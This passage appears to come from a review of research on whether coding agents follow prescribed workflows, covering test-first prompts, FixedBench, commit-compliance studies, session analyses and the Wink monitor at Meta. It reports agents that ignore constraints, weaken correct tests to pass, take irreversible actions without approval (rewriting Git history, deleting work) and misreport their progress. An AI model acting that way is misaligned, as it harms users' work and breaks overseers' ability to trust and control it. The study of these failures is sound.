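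This experiment measured whether agents wrote tests, but the prompts didn't require agents to write the tests before the code. It is therefore evidence against simply asking for more tests, but provides little evidence about writing tests first.

### A test-first prompt that seemed to do harm

Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, tested instructions to write tests before code. They ran Qwen3-Coder 30B, in a compressed version that fits on consumer hardware, on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Besides resolved issues, they counted regressions, which are existing tests that passed before the patch and failed after it. In a third setting, the agent also received a short skill and a text file that listed which tests cover which source files:

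| Result | Original prompt | Test-first prompt | Test-first prompt and test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Runs that produced a patch | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Existing tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 | 25 | 25 |

Alonso and colleagues conclude that a small model benefits from being told which tests to check, but that instructions on how to work can do harm. They suggest that the long instructions took up space the model needed for code, and that the agent attempted larger changes without knowing what they might break.

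The paper's own figures for individual issues make the harm look much less certain. On one Django issue, the test-first patch broke all 352 existing tests, while the original prompt's patch broke 4. Excluding that issue, the test-first prompt broke 447 tests (5.8 percent) and the original prompt broke 558 (6.3 percent), which slightly favours working test-first.

The benefit of the map is just as concentrated. Two issues in the astronomy library Astropy account for 390 of the 407 tests it seemed to save. With the map, the agent broke 12 tests instead of 322 on one issue and submitted no patch on the other. The number of patches that broke something hardly changed across the three settings. Because a single bad patch can decide such a comparison, settling the question would require repeated runs and counts of both the broken tests and the patches that broke them.

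Giving an agent the names of the relevant tests is still sensible and takes little effort. But the study doesn't show that this works better than giving it test-first instructions, because the agent that received the test names also received those instructions.

Mohsin and colleagues' strict test-first prompt was one of eight, each with a different working style. In 305 of 500 cases, at least one of the eight runs resolved the issue. This suggests that varying the process is worthwhile when a team can make several attempts, but the combined figure doesn't show how much the test-first prompt contributed.

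### Reproducing a bug that is already fixed

A red step can also show that the bug no longer needs fixing. If a test for the reported bug passes on the current code, someone may have fixed the bug already, and the agent should stop. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with FixedBench, a benchmark of 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified with the correct fix already in place. The agent receives the old bug report and passes if it leaves the program's code unchanged, although it may add tests or documentation.

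Five models, running in four harnesses, made unwanted changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases. The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. The figures are the share of runs that correctly left the code alone:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
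| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agents to reproduce the issue first had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Both improved only when the prompt also allowed them to leave the code unchanged.

A model judge's reading of the Sonnet 4.6 trajectories helps explain this. The agent reproduced the issue before editing in 42.5 percent of runs when given only the bug report, and in 70 percent when also told to reproduce the issue first. It identified the bug as already fixed in 79.5 percent of these latter runs but left the code unchanged in only 65.5 percent. So in at least 14 percent, the agent edited the code even though it had apparently identified the bug as fixed. The judge made a fair number of errors, so these percentages are rough.

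The prompt's wording may be partly to blame. The agent had to reproduce the issue and "then fix the issue", with no alternative if it found nothing to reproduce. An agent that edits working code under this prompt is making a bad decision, but it is also following the second step. GPT-5.4 mini's success rate rose only from 61.5 percent at the lowest thinking-time setting to 65.8 percent at the highest.

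Permission to stop can make an agent more likely to leave a faulty fix in place. In another 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues applied an incorrect fix from a weaker model, so the code still needed work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 70.7 percent of runs with only the bug report and in 81.3 percent with permission to stop. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figure rose from 77.3 to 93.6 percent. On ordinary unfixed issues, the permission did no measurable harm. A reproduction test that covers only the example in the bug report may pass on a partial fix, so the prompt should also ask the agent to try related inputs before it decides that the bug is gone.

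How often an agent reproduces bugs on one benchmark does not reliably predict how often it will do so elsewhere. In the study by Mohsin and colleagues, the untrained model reproduced the bug first in 94.4 percent of runs on SWE-bench Verified, 15.7 percent on SWE-bench Lite and 7.1 percent on SWE-bench Pro. Verified and Lite come from the same larger collection of issues, so the difference between them probably comes more from the set-up than from the difficulty of the bugs.

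### Turning the cycle into gates

*TDD Governance for Multi-Agent Code Generation via Prompt Engineering* (Hasanli, Kotilainen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that doesn't rely on the agent to follow the test-first order. A structured file holds rules taken from classic books on test-driven development. Some of the rules shape the prompts for the different model roles, and a separate program, the engine, enforces others.

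The models can change the project's files only by sending proposed changes to the engine, which checks each one before applying it. A planning model first breaks the request into steps and records whether the tests should fail or pass after each. In the red step, the prompt limits proposals to test files. The engine allows code for the feature only after a test has failed.

In the green step, the model gets at most three attempts to repair code that fails the test. The engine stops earlier if the same failure occurs twice in a row or a proposal changes nothing. Refactoring can start only once the tests pass, and it may not add features or edit tests. If a test fails during refactoring, the engine restores the previous version.

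Hasanli and colleagues describe the design but report no experiment, so we don't know whether the gates improve the code or how much overhead they add. Enforcing the order would rule out the run in which the agent wrote the discount before its tests. The misspelt module name is harder to catch because it also makes a test fail. The engine records the type of error, but the design uses this to detect repeated failures. A team building something similar could use the same information to reject a red step that fails because of an import error.

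### When the agent's own test is wrong

Strict test-first work depends on the test being right. If the agent misreads the request and writes a test that wrongly starts the discount at 200 euros, correct code fails the test and wrong code passes. In the bug-fixing experiment described earlier, Liu and colleagues found agents that kept changing their patches to satisfy an incorrect reproduction test. Under the gates above, such an agent would stop after three attempts instead of looping endlessly.

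Wrong tests are common, at least with smaller models. Mohsin and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder 30B, before they trained it further, write tests and ran them against a fixed set of correct and incorrect patches. The tests rejected 32 percent of the correct patches and accepted 30 percent of the incorrect ones. An agent that could never change its tests would often have to abandon good code. The researchers later trained the model to write tests that better distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones, and rewarded it partly for reproducing the bug first.

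*TDD-Agent* (2026) relaxes the rule. The agent still writes its tests first, but when one fails, it may revise the test, the code or both. When all the tests pass, a prompt suggests that it strengthen them before finishing. Being able to revise tests lets the agent fix a mistaken one, but also lets it weaken a correct one to get a pass. The final result looks the same in both cases, and Liang and colleagues point out that telling them apart requires a record of what changed in the test and why.

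A workable compromise is to treat tests differently depending on who wrote them. The agent shouldn't edit tests that a person supplied or that were already in the project, and should report any it believes to be wrong. It may correct its own new test if it cites the part of the request that the test got wrong and keeps the correction separate from any code change. It should then run the corrected test on the code from before the feature or fix. If the test passes there, the agent no longer has a test that failed before the change, and has to write a better one before it continues.

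## Compliance in real projects

In an ordinary project, the maintainers write the rules, often loosely, and nobody scores the agent's runs against them, as researchers do with the rules they choose for a benchmark. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 repositories, found that most of those with agent instructions had at least one rule about the agent's workflow. Some rules cover the description that accompanies a proposed change, and in 27.2 percent of the files with such rules, maintainers ask for a test plan.

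Evidence on whether agents follow prescribed processes comes from their commits, from conversations in which developers object, and from model-written reviews of whole runs. The percentages from these sources measure different things, so they can't be compared.

### Turning written rules into scripts

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) matches context files from public GitHub projects with the commits that agents made while each version of a file was in effect. The data cover 621 file versions and 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code or Codex in 268 repositories. The researchers kept only commits that they could attribute to an agent with high confidence, such as those made by a bot account. The context files come from a collection published in 2025, so the results probably describe models from that year or earlier.

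A small language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files. The researchers kept those that were stated directly, asked for something concrete, and could be checked from the files in a commit. An instruction to run a linter, a program that looks for style errors and common mistakes, meets only the first two conditions because a tidy file looks the same whether or not the agent ran the linter.

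For each remaining rule, such as one requiring method names to use camelCase, a second model then wrote ten candidate checking scripts and ten test cases. Each test case paired an invented commit that obeyed the rule with one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it passed at least two test cases and another candidate agreed with it on at least 60 percent of those it passed. The accepted script then checked the real commits made under that version of the file that changed a relevant type of file. For each commit, it received the commit message, the branch name, and the changed files as they were before and after the commit.

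Many rules dropped out along the way, and rules about the development process dropped out faster than most:

| Stage | All rules | Development-process rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stated directly and concrete | 8,726 | 373 |
| Also checkable from a commit | 6,552 | 221 |
| Obtained an accepted script | 4,123 | 130 |
| Had at least one relevant commit | 2,053 | 50 |

The results therefore describe 24 percent of the concrete rules and 13 percent of the concrete process rules.

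### Rules that agents always or never followed

Voria and colleagues calculated the share of relevant commits that complied with each of the 2,053 rules. These shares averaged 59.8 percent, well below the 80 to 86 percent of checks that agents passed in OctoBench, though the rules, models and scoring all differ. A rule with one relevant commit counts as much in this average as a rule with hundreds.

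Few rules had a compliance rate near the mean. Agents followed 1,116 rules (54.4 percent) in every commit checked, 766 (37.3 percent) in none, and the other 171 in some. Part of this split arises because 540 rules had only one relevant commit, so their compliance rate could only be 0 or 100 percent. But the split remained without those rules, and among rules with at least five relevant commits, agents still followed 86.2 percent either in every commit or in none. If agents had followed each rule at random 60 percent of the time, this would have been true of at most about 9 percent of these rules (0.6^5 + 0.4^5).

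Voria and colleagues infer that spot checks give little assurance, because a reviewer may sample only rules that agents follow and miss those they never follow. That is sound advice, but faulty scripts could also make agents appear to follow some rules and never follow others. When one of the researchers inspected 94 accepted scripts, only 67 (71.3 percent) implemented their rule correctly. The most common fault was to treat an example as the requirement. Suppose a rule in a context file is to name service classes after what they handle, "for example OrderService". A script that accepts only the name OrderService will fail nearly every commit, however well the agent names its classes. If faulty scripts were as common among the 2,053 evaluated rules, about 590 rules would have unreliable results, compared with the 766 that agents apparently never followed. Voria and colleagues don't report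 how many of the faulty scripts were for rules in that group of 766.

Other errors make agents look better than they are. About 62 percent of the accepted scripts reported compliance when a commit contained nothing relevant to check. The researchers excluded such commits by file type, but a rule about database code written in Python would still be checked against a commit that changed only a Python script for resizing images. The scripts also checked whole files and not just the agent's changes, so an agent could fail because of code it never touched. Some of these errors raise measured compliance and others lower it, and Voria and colleagues say they cannot work out the net effect.

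There was also no comparison with commits made without the rule, so some of the 1,116 rules may describe what agents do anyway. Controlled experiments do show that context files can strongly affect agents' behavior. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Xu and Wu, 2026) found that Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90 percent of choices. The same paper cites an experiment in which agents opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs without a reminder. Agents could therefore fail to follow a rule because it is in a linked document that the harness never loads.

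### Differences between agents

Copilot's commits complied with their project's rules more often than those of Claude Code or Codex. The mean compliance rate per rule was 66.0 percent for Copilot, 52.2 percent for Claude Code and 51.2 percent for Codex. When the researchers required at least three or five commits per rule, Copilot's lead over Claude Code remained but its lead over Codex did not, because only 117 Codex rules had any results even without that minimum.

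Copilot's lead over Claude Code is smaller than it looks from the means, with an effect size (Cliff's delta) of about 0.15. Across random pairs of one Copilot rule and one Claude Code rule, the Copilot rule would have the higher compliance rate more often than the Claude Code rule, by about 15 percentage points.

The comparison also does not show that Copilot follows rules better than the other agents, because it did not adjust for differences in language and rules among the three sets of projects. Any agent will comply more in a project that mostly prescribes naming conventions than in one that prescribes much about testing. Compliance averaged 63.6 percent for rules on implementation details and 49.2 percent for rules on testing, the only difference between rule types that held in every check.

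### Process rules and what a commit leaves out

Rules about the development process had a mean compliance of 34.0 percent and a median of 0, so the scripts found no compliant commits for at least half of the 50 rules. In the full sample, compliance with these rules was significantly lower than with rules on documentation, implementation, and building and running the software.

None of those three differences remained significant in the sensitivity check. Requiring at least three commits per rule left 14 process rules with mean compliance of 25.0 percent, and requiring five left 7 with a mean of 21.4 percent. The mean stayed low, so the differences most likely lost significance because too few rules remained. It is reasonable to suspect that agents follow process rules less often, but so few rules can't establish it, especially when nearly three in ten scripts may be wrong.

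The 50 rules are also unrepresentative of process rules in general. A rule got a script only if compliance was visible in a changed file, a commit message or a branch name. Conventions for naming branches or wording commit messages meet that condition, but most of the processes described in earlier sections don't, because they concern what the agent did before it committed.

A commit records the state of the project before and after a change. As in the discount example from the previous section, it can contain the same files whether the agent wrote the tests first or last. It can also look the same whether or not the agent first read half the project or had a plan approved.

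If an agent commits after each step, the history shows some of the order in which it worked, but not what it did between commits. The scripts in this study examined one commit at a time, so they would have missed that order too. Maintainers who want to use a project's history as evidence have to require a commit at each stage.

### Breakdowns that developers objected to

Conversations between developers and agents contain some of what commits leave out. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. Of these, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. The other 5,785 came from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs.

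The researchers looked for episodes of misalignment, which they define as breakdowns that become visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. GPT-5.4 read each session and identified 29,896 possible episodes. In a second pass, it discarded those that the conversation didn't support, such as a claim that the agent should have asked first when the developer had never complained. That left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93 percent genuine.

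Agents violated a constraint set by the developer in 38.33 percent of the 16,118 episodes, making this the largest of seven categories. Several examples concern process. Developers told agents to reuse an existing to-do list, or to mark a task as done only after explicit approval, and the agents ignored these instructions even after repeated objections. Others asked an agent to stop requesting confirmation, but it kept asking. In *SWE-chat*, one user asked for an update to a README file and had to interrupt when the agent began running installation commands instead.

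The category is much broader than process, however. It also includes a case where an agent turned a small database change, allowing empty values in one column, into a full migration. In the episode that Tang and colleagues present as typical, an agent's changes to a cloud configuration deleted user accounts and then put them at risk of deletion again. According to the episode's description, the agent "should have" inferred the constraint from the first loss. Nobody has counted how many of the violations concern the order of work, approvals or stopping points.

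### A share of breakdowns is not a failure rate

The 38.33 percent comes to about 6,200 violations, or an average of three for every ten sessions, although a single session could contain several. It isn't the share of instructions that agents break, which can't be calculated without the total number of constraints that developers set, including those that agents respected without anyone remarking on it. The study doesn't include that total.

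The share of episodes that are constraint violations can be misleading. Violations were more frequent in sessions inside a code editor than in sessions run from a terminal, at roughly 4.3 and 2.5 per 100 turns, even though they made up a smaller share of episodes in editors (32.26 percent, compared with 49.49 percent in terminals). These rates come from multiplying each share by the total number of breakdowns per turn, which was 0.132 in editors and 0.051 in terminals. The comparison is still rough, because developers tend to delegate larger pieces of work from a terminal, so each turn covers more.

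Breakdowns per turn declined between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share of them that were constraint violations rose. Violations per turn could still have fallen. For example, if breakdowns fell from 20 to 10 per 100 turns and the share rose from 30 to 45 percent, violations would fall from 6 to 4.5 per 100 turns. Tang and colleagues don't report whether violations per turn went up or down.

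Among complaints about agents on Reddit, by contrast, the share about agents not following directions fell. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 4,367 that described an agent mishandling delegated work. These posts contained 6,623 separate failures. The agent had ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0 percent of the failures, and in 11.5 percent it had departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. Together with two smaller categories, such failures fell from 31.43 to 20.65 percent of reports over the period. Complaints about agents that ran on without progress or wasted resources grew at the same time, which could by itself have lowered the share of the other complaints.

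Mittal and colleagues also tested whether the failures users complain about most are the ones they experience most. They showed short scenarios to 73 regular users of agents and asked whether each had happened to them. How often Reddit users reported a type of failure was almost uncorrelated with how many participants had experienced it (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, so the individual figures are rough. Participants also thought that the most serious failures were the hardest to notice, which suggests that users don't report some of them.

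Session logs are closer to the events than Reddit posts, but they too contain no objection to count when a developer quietly corrects the code or never notices that the agent skipped a step. Tang and colleagues point out that people are more likely to object to a broken instruction than to a small bug they can fix themselves. This probably inflates the share of constraint violations.

### Causes, damage and false reports

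The sessions also offer some evidence on why agents break constraints. GPT-5.4 attributed 4.91 percent of the violations to default behavior that overrode the developer's explicit preference. For example, one agent that was told to keep a script minimal added checks for data that had already passed validation. Nearly three-quarters of the violations went into a residual category for agents that had clearly received an instruction and didn't follow it. Defaults may well have caused many of these too, but a log rarely shows why an agent ignored a to-do list. The 4.91 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how often defaults cause violations. The two human experts agreed on the cause in only 65 percent of cases.

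In 90.50 percent of all breakdown episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Just 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of those the agent exceeded an explicit limit on its authority. One agent finalised a release without confirmation, and another rewrote the project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work. Failures of approval steps seem to have serious consequences only rarely, but these cases are a good reason to enforce such steps with more than a prompt instruction.

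Agents' own reports are poor evidence that they followed a process. In 22.58 percent of episodes, the agent misreported the state of its work, typically by declaring success too early. In more than a quarter of these cases, the agent also violated a constraint, claiming to have met a condition when the conversation showed that it hadn't. A developer who asks "Did you run the tests first?" may get a confident yes even if the agent didn't, so the trajectory is better evidence than the agent's answer.

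### Reviews of complete runs

Researchers who read entire trajectories don't have to wait for an objection. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Explyt, which sells a coding assistant, uses to test its own product. The benchmark is only partly field evidence. The researchers built 16 Java tasks from interviews with programmers about their recent work and from anonymised summaries of how customers used the assistant. A language model plays the user twice in each task, once relaxed and once irritable, which gives 32 runs per agent.

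Many of the tasks set a strict procedure. The agent may have to investigate first, present a plan, wait for approval, and announce each step with a set phrase. GPT-5.4 reviews each run on five aspects. One is whether the agent followed the user's rules, steps and ordering, which is judged regardless of how good the result was.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at least 15 of the 32 reviews reported that the agent skipped or merged steps, edited files or ran tests before approval, or failed to stop at a required checkpoint. In one case it jumped from step 2 to step 8, and in another it edited files when it was supposed to be investigating. At least 14 reviews also reported breaches of the required message format, such as a missing step heading, though many developers would forgive these.

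Both the model and the tasks are atypical. The researchers printed this report in full as an example, and in the main text they single out Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for doing worse than its reputation suggests. It came twelfth of 17 combinations of model and harness for overall quality. Each task appears twice, so the 15 reviews could involve as few as eight tasks. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in Explyt's harness, averaged 75 out of 100 for following instructions, against 52 for Gemini. That average means at least 8 of its 32 runs got less than full marks, but the paper doesn't give a comparable count of skipped steps for Opus.

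The Gemini runs show that checking the final result reveals little about process. Of the 32 runs, 23 passed every automatic check of the result, such as running the project's tests. At least 15 of the 32 had a workflow failure, so at least 6 must have passed every check despite having one.

The reviews can also show separately whether an agent followed a procedure's steps and whether it achieved the procedure's purpose. GPT-5.5 was often better than Opus 4.7 at keeping steps apart and waiting for confirmation, but Opus more often covered what the user needed. Someone choosing an agent for work with mandatory approvals might weigh these results differently from someone who uses a procedure only to get better code.

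These verdicts deserve less confidence than the precise counts suggest. Podivilov and colleagues have not published a comparison of their judge with human reviewers. When the judge reviewed the same Gemini runs for general pitfalls instead of instruction-following, it reported skipped steps or premature action in 11 runs rather than 15. The paper is also inconsistent about DeepSeek V4 Pro and the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash. It says Pro has a statistically significant advantage in following instructions, especially in waiting between steps. But the report it cites gives p = 0.855 for waiting, which is no evidence of a difference, and shows that Flash won 14 comparisons on the order of steps while Pro won 10.

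### One rule in three kinds of record

Take a project whose context file says, "Propose a plan and wait for approval before you edit anything. Start every commit message with the ticket number." The three kinds of record would capture different parts of what happens next:

| What the agent does | Commits | Developers' objections | Review of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits before approval, and the developer objects | No trace | Recorded | Recorded |
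| Edits before approval, and nobody objects | No trace | No trace | Recorded |
| Waits for approval | No trace | No trace | Recorded |
| Leaves out the ticket number | Recorded | Recorded only if someone objects | Recorded if the agent made the commit itself |

As the third row shows, objections can't yield a failure rate because they don't record the times an agent complied. Commits record both success and failure, but only for rules like the one about ticket numbers. A review of the full run covers every row if the judge notices the breach. Such reviews are expensive, and in AgentLens they depend on a simulated user who may give approval more readily than a real colleague would.

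A team can measure the compliance rate properly by reviewing a random sample of real sessions in full, rather than only those that drew complaints, and recording each occasion on which a rule applied and whether the agent followed it. The sample needs to be larger than one might expect. An agent that breaks a rule one time in ten has about a 4 percent chance of getting through 30 occasions without a breach (0.9^30), so 30 occasions without a breach only make failure rates above 10 percent unlikely.

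### Models released since September 2026

No field study appears to have measured how often models released since September 2026 follow a prescribed process. The session data end in April 2026, the Reddit posts end in June, and AgentLens appeared in July. The study of commits uses context files from a collection published in 2025.

The closest recent work, *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), replays recorded sessions with new models. It replaces the original developer with a simulated user who has the same goals and objections. If the developer complained about a premature commit, for example, the simulated user complains only if the new agent also commits too early. The study tested five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on 58 tasks. It scored each run by the share of the user's goals it met, adjusted for how many messages the user had to send.

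A skipped step affects this score only if it makes the user write again or leaves a goal unmet, so the ranking is a weak measure of compliance. Another weakness is that in about half of the 178 replays in a separate test, the simulated users asked for extra work that the real developer had never requested. Still, the method could measure compliance fairly directly if someone applied it to sessions with explicit process rules and counted how often each new model broke the rules.

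Vendor guidance suggests that the issue persists. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has separate advice for agents that end a turn before the work is done, for system prompts with approval rules, and for instructions written for earlier models, though it gives no frequencies. A team therefore can't assume that a context file tuned to one model will have the same effect on the next, and should repeat its sample of sessions after an upgrade.

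## Instructions, reminders and correction during the run

If an agent skips steps, a team can try to correct it while still letting the model choose each next step. Rewording the rule takes almost no effort. Repeating it during the run, dividing the work into shorter sessions, and having a monitor send corrections take progressively more. None of these guarantees that the agent will perform the required step.

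### Turning a vague rule into a usable one

"Plan carefully before you make changes" hardly constrains an agent. Almost any reasoning before an edit satisfies it, and neither the model nor a reviewer can tell when the planning is finished. A more useful rule has a trigger, an action, evidence that the agent took the action, and a stopping point. For example:

> Before your first edit to any file under `src/`, write `plan.md`. List the files you will change and the test that will show the change works. Then end your turn. Do not edit anything else until I reply "approved".

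The rule requires the agent to write a plan to a file before its first edit under `src/`, then end its turn and wait for the user's approval. The file is evidence that the agent wrote the plan, and a script can check that the approval came before the edit. The plan may still be poor, but a reviewer can object to a specific file or test named in it.

The instruction "Test thoroughly" could become "After each edit to the pricing code, run its tests and quote the last line of the output. If the same test fails three times, stop and report it." Stopping after three failures also limits the endless revision that Claude Sonnet 4 showed in the EvoDev experiment.

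*OPRD* (2026), which describes a way to train coding agents with reminders, applies similar criteria. It keeps a reminder only if the agent can see the trigger without knowing the correct answer and the next action is local and checkable. This excludes advice such as "if your patch is wrong, investigate further", because the agent doesn't know that its patch is wrong. A reminder also must not reveal the fix or add a requirement.

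Precise rules are longer, so a team should save them for the steps that matter most. In *A Phased Workflow for Operating LLM-Based Coding Agents*, Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues (2026) describe how their team at Infobip, a cloud communications company, adds a one-line correction to its project instructions when an agent repeats a mistake across sessions. They keep corrections this short because models follow instructions less accurately as the number of instructions grows.

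None of the studies discussed here directly compares vague process rules with precise ones. The closest evidence is from FixedBench, where both models did much better on already-fixed bugs when the prompt included instructions for what to do if they couldn't reproduce the bug.

### Repeating the plan every five steps

An agent can stop following even a precise rule during a long run. Bui gives the example of an agent whose system prompt tells it to run tests after every edit. The agent does this for the first few turns and then stops, although the instruction is still in the prompt.

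One remedy is to repeat the instruction. In the reminder setting of their bug-fixing experiment, Liu and colleagues put the standard four-phase plan back into the prompt every five steps. The table gives plan compliance, first for resolved runs and then for unresolved ones:

| Model | Standard plan | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 / 0.77 | About the same |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 / 0.81 | Higher |
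| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.71 / 0.42 |
| Devstral-small | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.91 |

Only DeepSeek-V3 clearly followed the plan more closely. Liu and colleagues describe compliance as similar for the other three models, but DeepSeek-R1's unresolved runs don't fit that description. They contained on average only 28 percent of the plan's phases and nothing outside the plan. They resemble the runs that ended early with malformed tool calls when the researchers changed the prompt in other ways.

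Liu and colleagues report that all four models nevertheless resolved more issues with the reminders, including among issues that had the same outcome in all three standard runs. Closer compliance therefore can't explain the whole gain. They say the reminders kept agents from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated directories. That would help without changing the compliance score, which doesn't depend on how often an agent repeats a phase.

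The experiment had no neutral reminder for comparison, such as the bug report repeated every five steps, so it can't show whether the agents benefited from the plan's content or from a regular prompt to return to the task. It also tested the reminder setting in only one run.

Reminders of this kind add little to a run's token use. A 150-token plan inserted every five steps into a 53-step run adds about 38,000 input tokens, because each later call resends all the earlier copies. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.42 million tokens per task for an unmonitored agent with runs of that length. The larger risk is that the reminder doesn't fit the agent's situation. For example, an agent that has sensibly given up on a reproduction test will keep being told to write one.

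### Reminders at the point of decision

OpenDev, the terminal agent that Bui describes, sends a short reminder about a single step just before the agent is likely to skip it. A reminder might read, "You edited the pricing code but have not run its tests. Run them before you finish." Sending one uses fewer tokens than repeating the whole system prompt, most of which is irrelevant at that moment.

In Bui's early experiments, agents complied noticeably more often when these reminders arrived as user messages than as system messages, even though system messages officially rank higher in products such as Codex. OpenDev also limits how often it sends some reminders. If the agent still doesn't respond, the harness lets it continue, which avoids a loop but means the agent can skip the step.

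*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) compared short reminders with more elaborate help. It analysed 1,350 runs of SWE-agent with three models on 90 bug-fixing tasks. In one run, the agent issued the same search three times in a row. A monitor added a reminder to the search result, and the agent switched to running tests.

Agents made a substantive change after 61.6 to 90.9 percent of justified warnings about detours, depending on the setting. Short reminders had the highest response rate overall, ahead of structured feedback and advice from a second model. But the agents fixed about as many bugs as they did without help. A team that needs a step for reasons other than fixing bugs, such as leaving a record for auditors, can still count the change in behaviour as a success.

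Repeating information the agent has already found may not help either. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) added a Gemma 4 agent's latest finding back into its prompt. In the main comparison, the agent resolved 29 of 48 tasks with this reminder and 25 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Repeat runs of the same task ended differently in roughly a fifth of cases, so testing a reminder on a few dozen tasks also requires several runs per setting.

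### Dividing the work into four phases

A developer can also keep instructions prominent by ending the session and starting a new one that contains only what the next phase needs. The Infobip team works this way:

| Phase | What happens | What the next phase receives |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The agent explores with read-only and search tools, and the developer checks every finding | A research document |
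| Planning | Developer and agent discuss the approach, and the developer keeps only the settled decisions | A written plan |
| Task definition | The plan becomes tasks that each fit into one session | A record for each task |
| Implementation | The agent does one task per fresh session, validates it, logs the result, commits and stops | Updated task status, a log and a commit |

Research and planning happen once per project, and the other two phases repeat. A task record lists an identifier, the goal, dependencies, relevant code, acceptance criteria and a validation method. For the shop discount in the earlier example, the goal would be 10 percent off orders of 100 euros or more, and one acceptance criterion would be that a 100-euro order costs 90 euros. If a session breaks off, the agent in the next session reads the records, the log and the latest commit and continues from there.

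Human review is heaviest in the first two phases. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a mistake in the research can carry over into the plan and then the code, and that correcting generated code can make it bloated and fragile. When a task turns out to be poorly defined, the developer rewrites the definition instead of patching the code.

The team avoids dedicated planning modes because, in its experience, they push the agent to finalise a plan before it understands the problem. These modes also protect against early edits, so teams mainly concerned about unapproved edits may prefer to use them.

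Kapetanovic and colleagues present the workflow as an experience report. They have no effectiveness metrics and say practitioners currently can't measure whether such a workflow works better than unstructured delegation. They suggest measuring the task success rate per session and how often instructions need correcting.

The workflow gives each session a short context and a natural stopping point, which should both make a process easier to follow. The main drawback is the time it takes the developer at the start of a project, which is hardly justified for a small fix. Details can also get lost when the developer condenses a long discussion into a file. Within a session, the agent can still write the code before its tests.

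### How Wink corrects agents at Meta

A monitor can intervene during a session, whereas dividing the work puts a person between phases. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Meta uses with its internal coding assistant, which serves thousands of developers.

To decide what to look for, the researchers first read hundreds of sessions that developers had marked with "Dislike". They then used a language model to classify about 42,800 sessions from five weeks of normal use:

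| Category | What the agent does | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Specification drift: instructions not followed | Ignores an explicit instruction or constraint, or omits key details | 15.95% |
| Specification drift: unrequested changes | Edits something the user didn't ask it to touch | 6.62% |
| Reasoning problems: infinite loops | Repeats actions without progress | 5.21% |
| Tool call failures | Keeps calling tools wrongly or ignores their errors | 14.02% |
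| At least one of these | | 29.2% |

Specification drift includes departures from a prescribed process, but also off-topic answers and excessive explanations, so the 15.95 percent is not a rate of process violations. The researchers also required only 80 percent precision from their classifiers, so up to one in five flagged sessions may have been flagged wrongly.

In one session, the user asked for a code review with a particular tool in its "thorough" mode, but the agent collected the changes and read the code itself. Wink detected this and told the agent which tool and setting to use. The agent then completed the review as requested.

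With Wink, the harness sends the trajectory so far to an observer model every few steps. The observer checks it for the listed problems while the agent continues working. If it finds one, it writes a correction with things to do and avoid. The harness inserts this text into the conversation after the agent's next action, and the user doesn't see it. Because the agent doesn't wait for the observer, a correction can arrive too late.

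### Recovery rates and the live test

Agents recovered in 90.9 percent of sessions with a single correction and 79.1 percent of sessions with several. For specification drift alone, the rates were 87.8 and 78.5 percent. A judge model counted an agent as recovered if, over the next 15 steps, it made progress without repeating the problem.

The 90.9 percent figure overstates how often a first correction works, because the researchers grouped sessions by the number of corrections. If the first correction fails, Wink is likely to send another, and the session is then counted in the group with several corrections. Across all 10,554 sessions, the recovery rate was 85 percent. In manual checks of a few dozen sessions, the judge's precision was about 86 percent, so some of these recoveries weren't real.

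Some agents would also have recovered without help, so Nanda and colleagues ran a separate test in which the observer checked some sessions without sending corrections. It found a problem in 18.6 percent of checks in those sessions, compared with 15.1 percent in sessions where it sent corrections. This is an improvement, but a much smaller one than the recovery rates suggest. The statistical test also treated checks as independent, although each session contributed about five, so the result is less certain than its very low p-value implies.

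In a 15-day live test, half of the traffic had Wink switched on. With Wink, tokens per session fell by 5.3 percent and the number of times an engineer had to intervene fell by 4.2 percent. The share of failed tool calls dropped from 5.29 to 5.07 percent. Nanda and colleagues don't report the effect on specification drift or on the quality of the finished code, and they don't say whether the token count includes tokens used by the observer itself.

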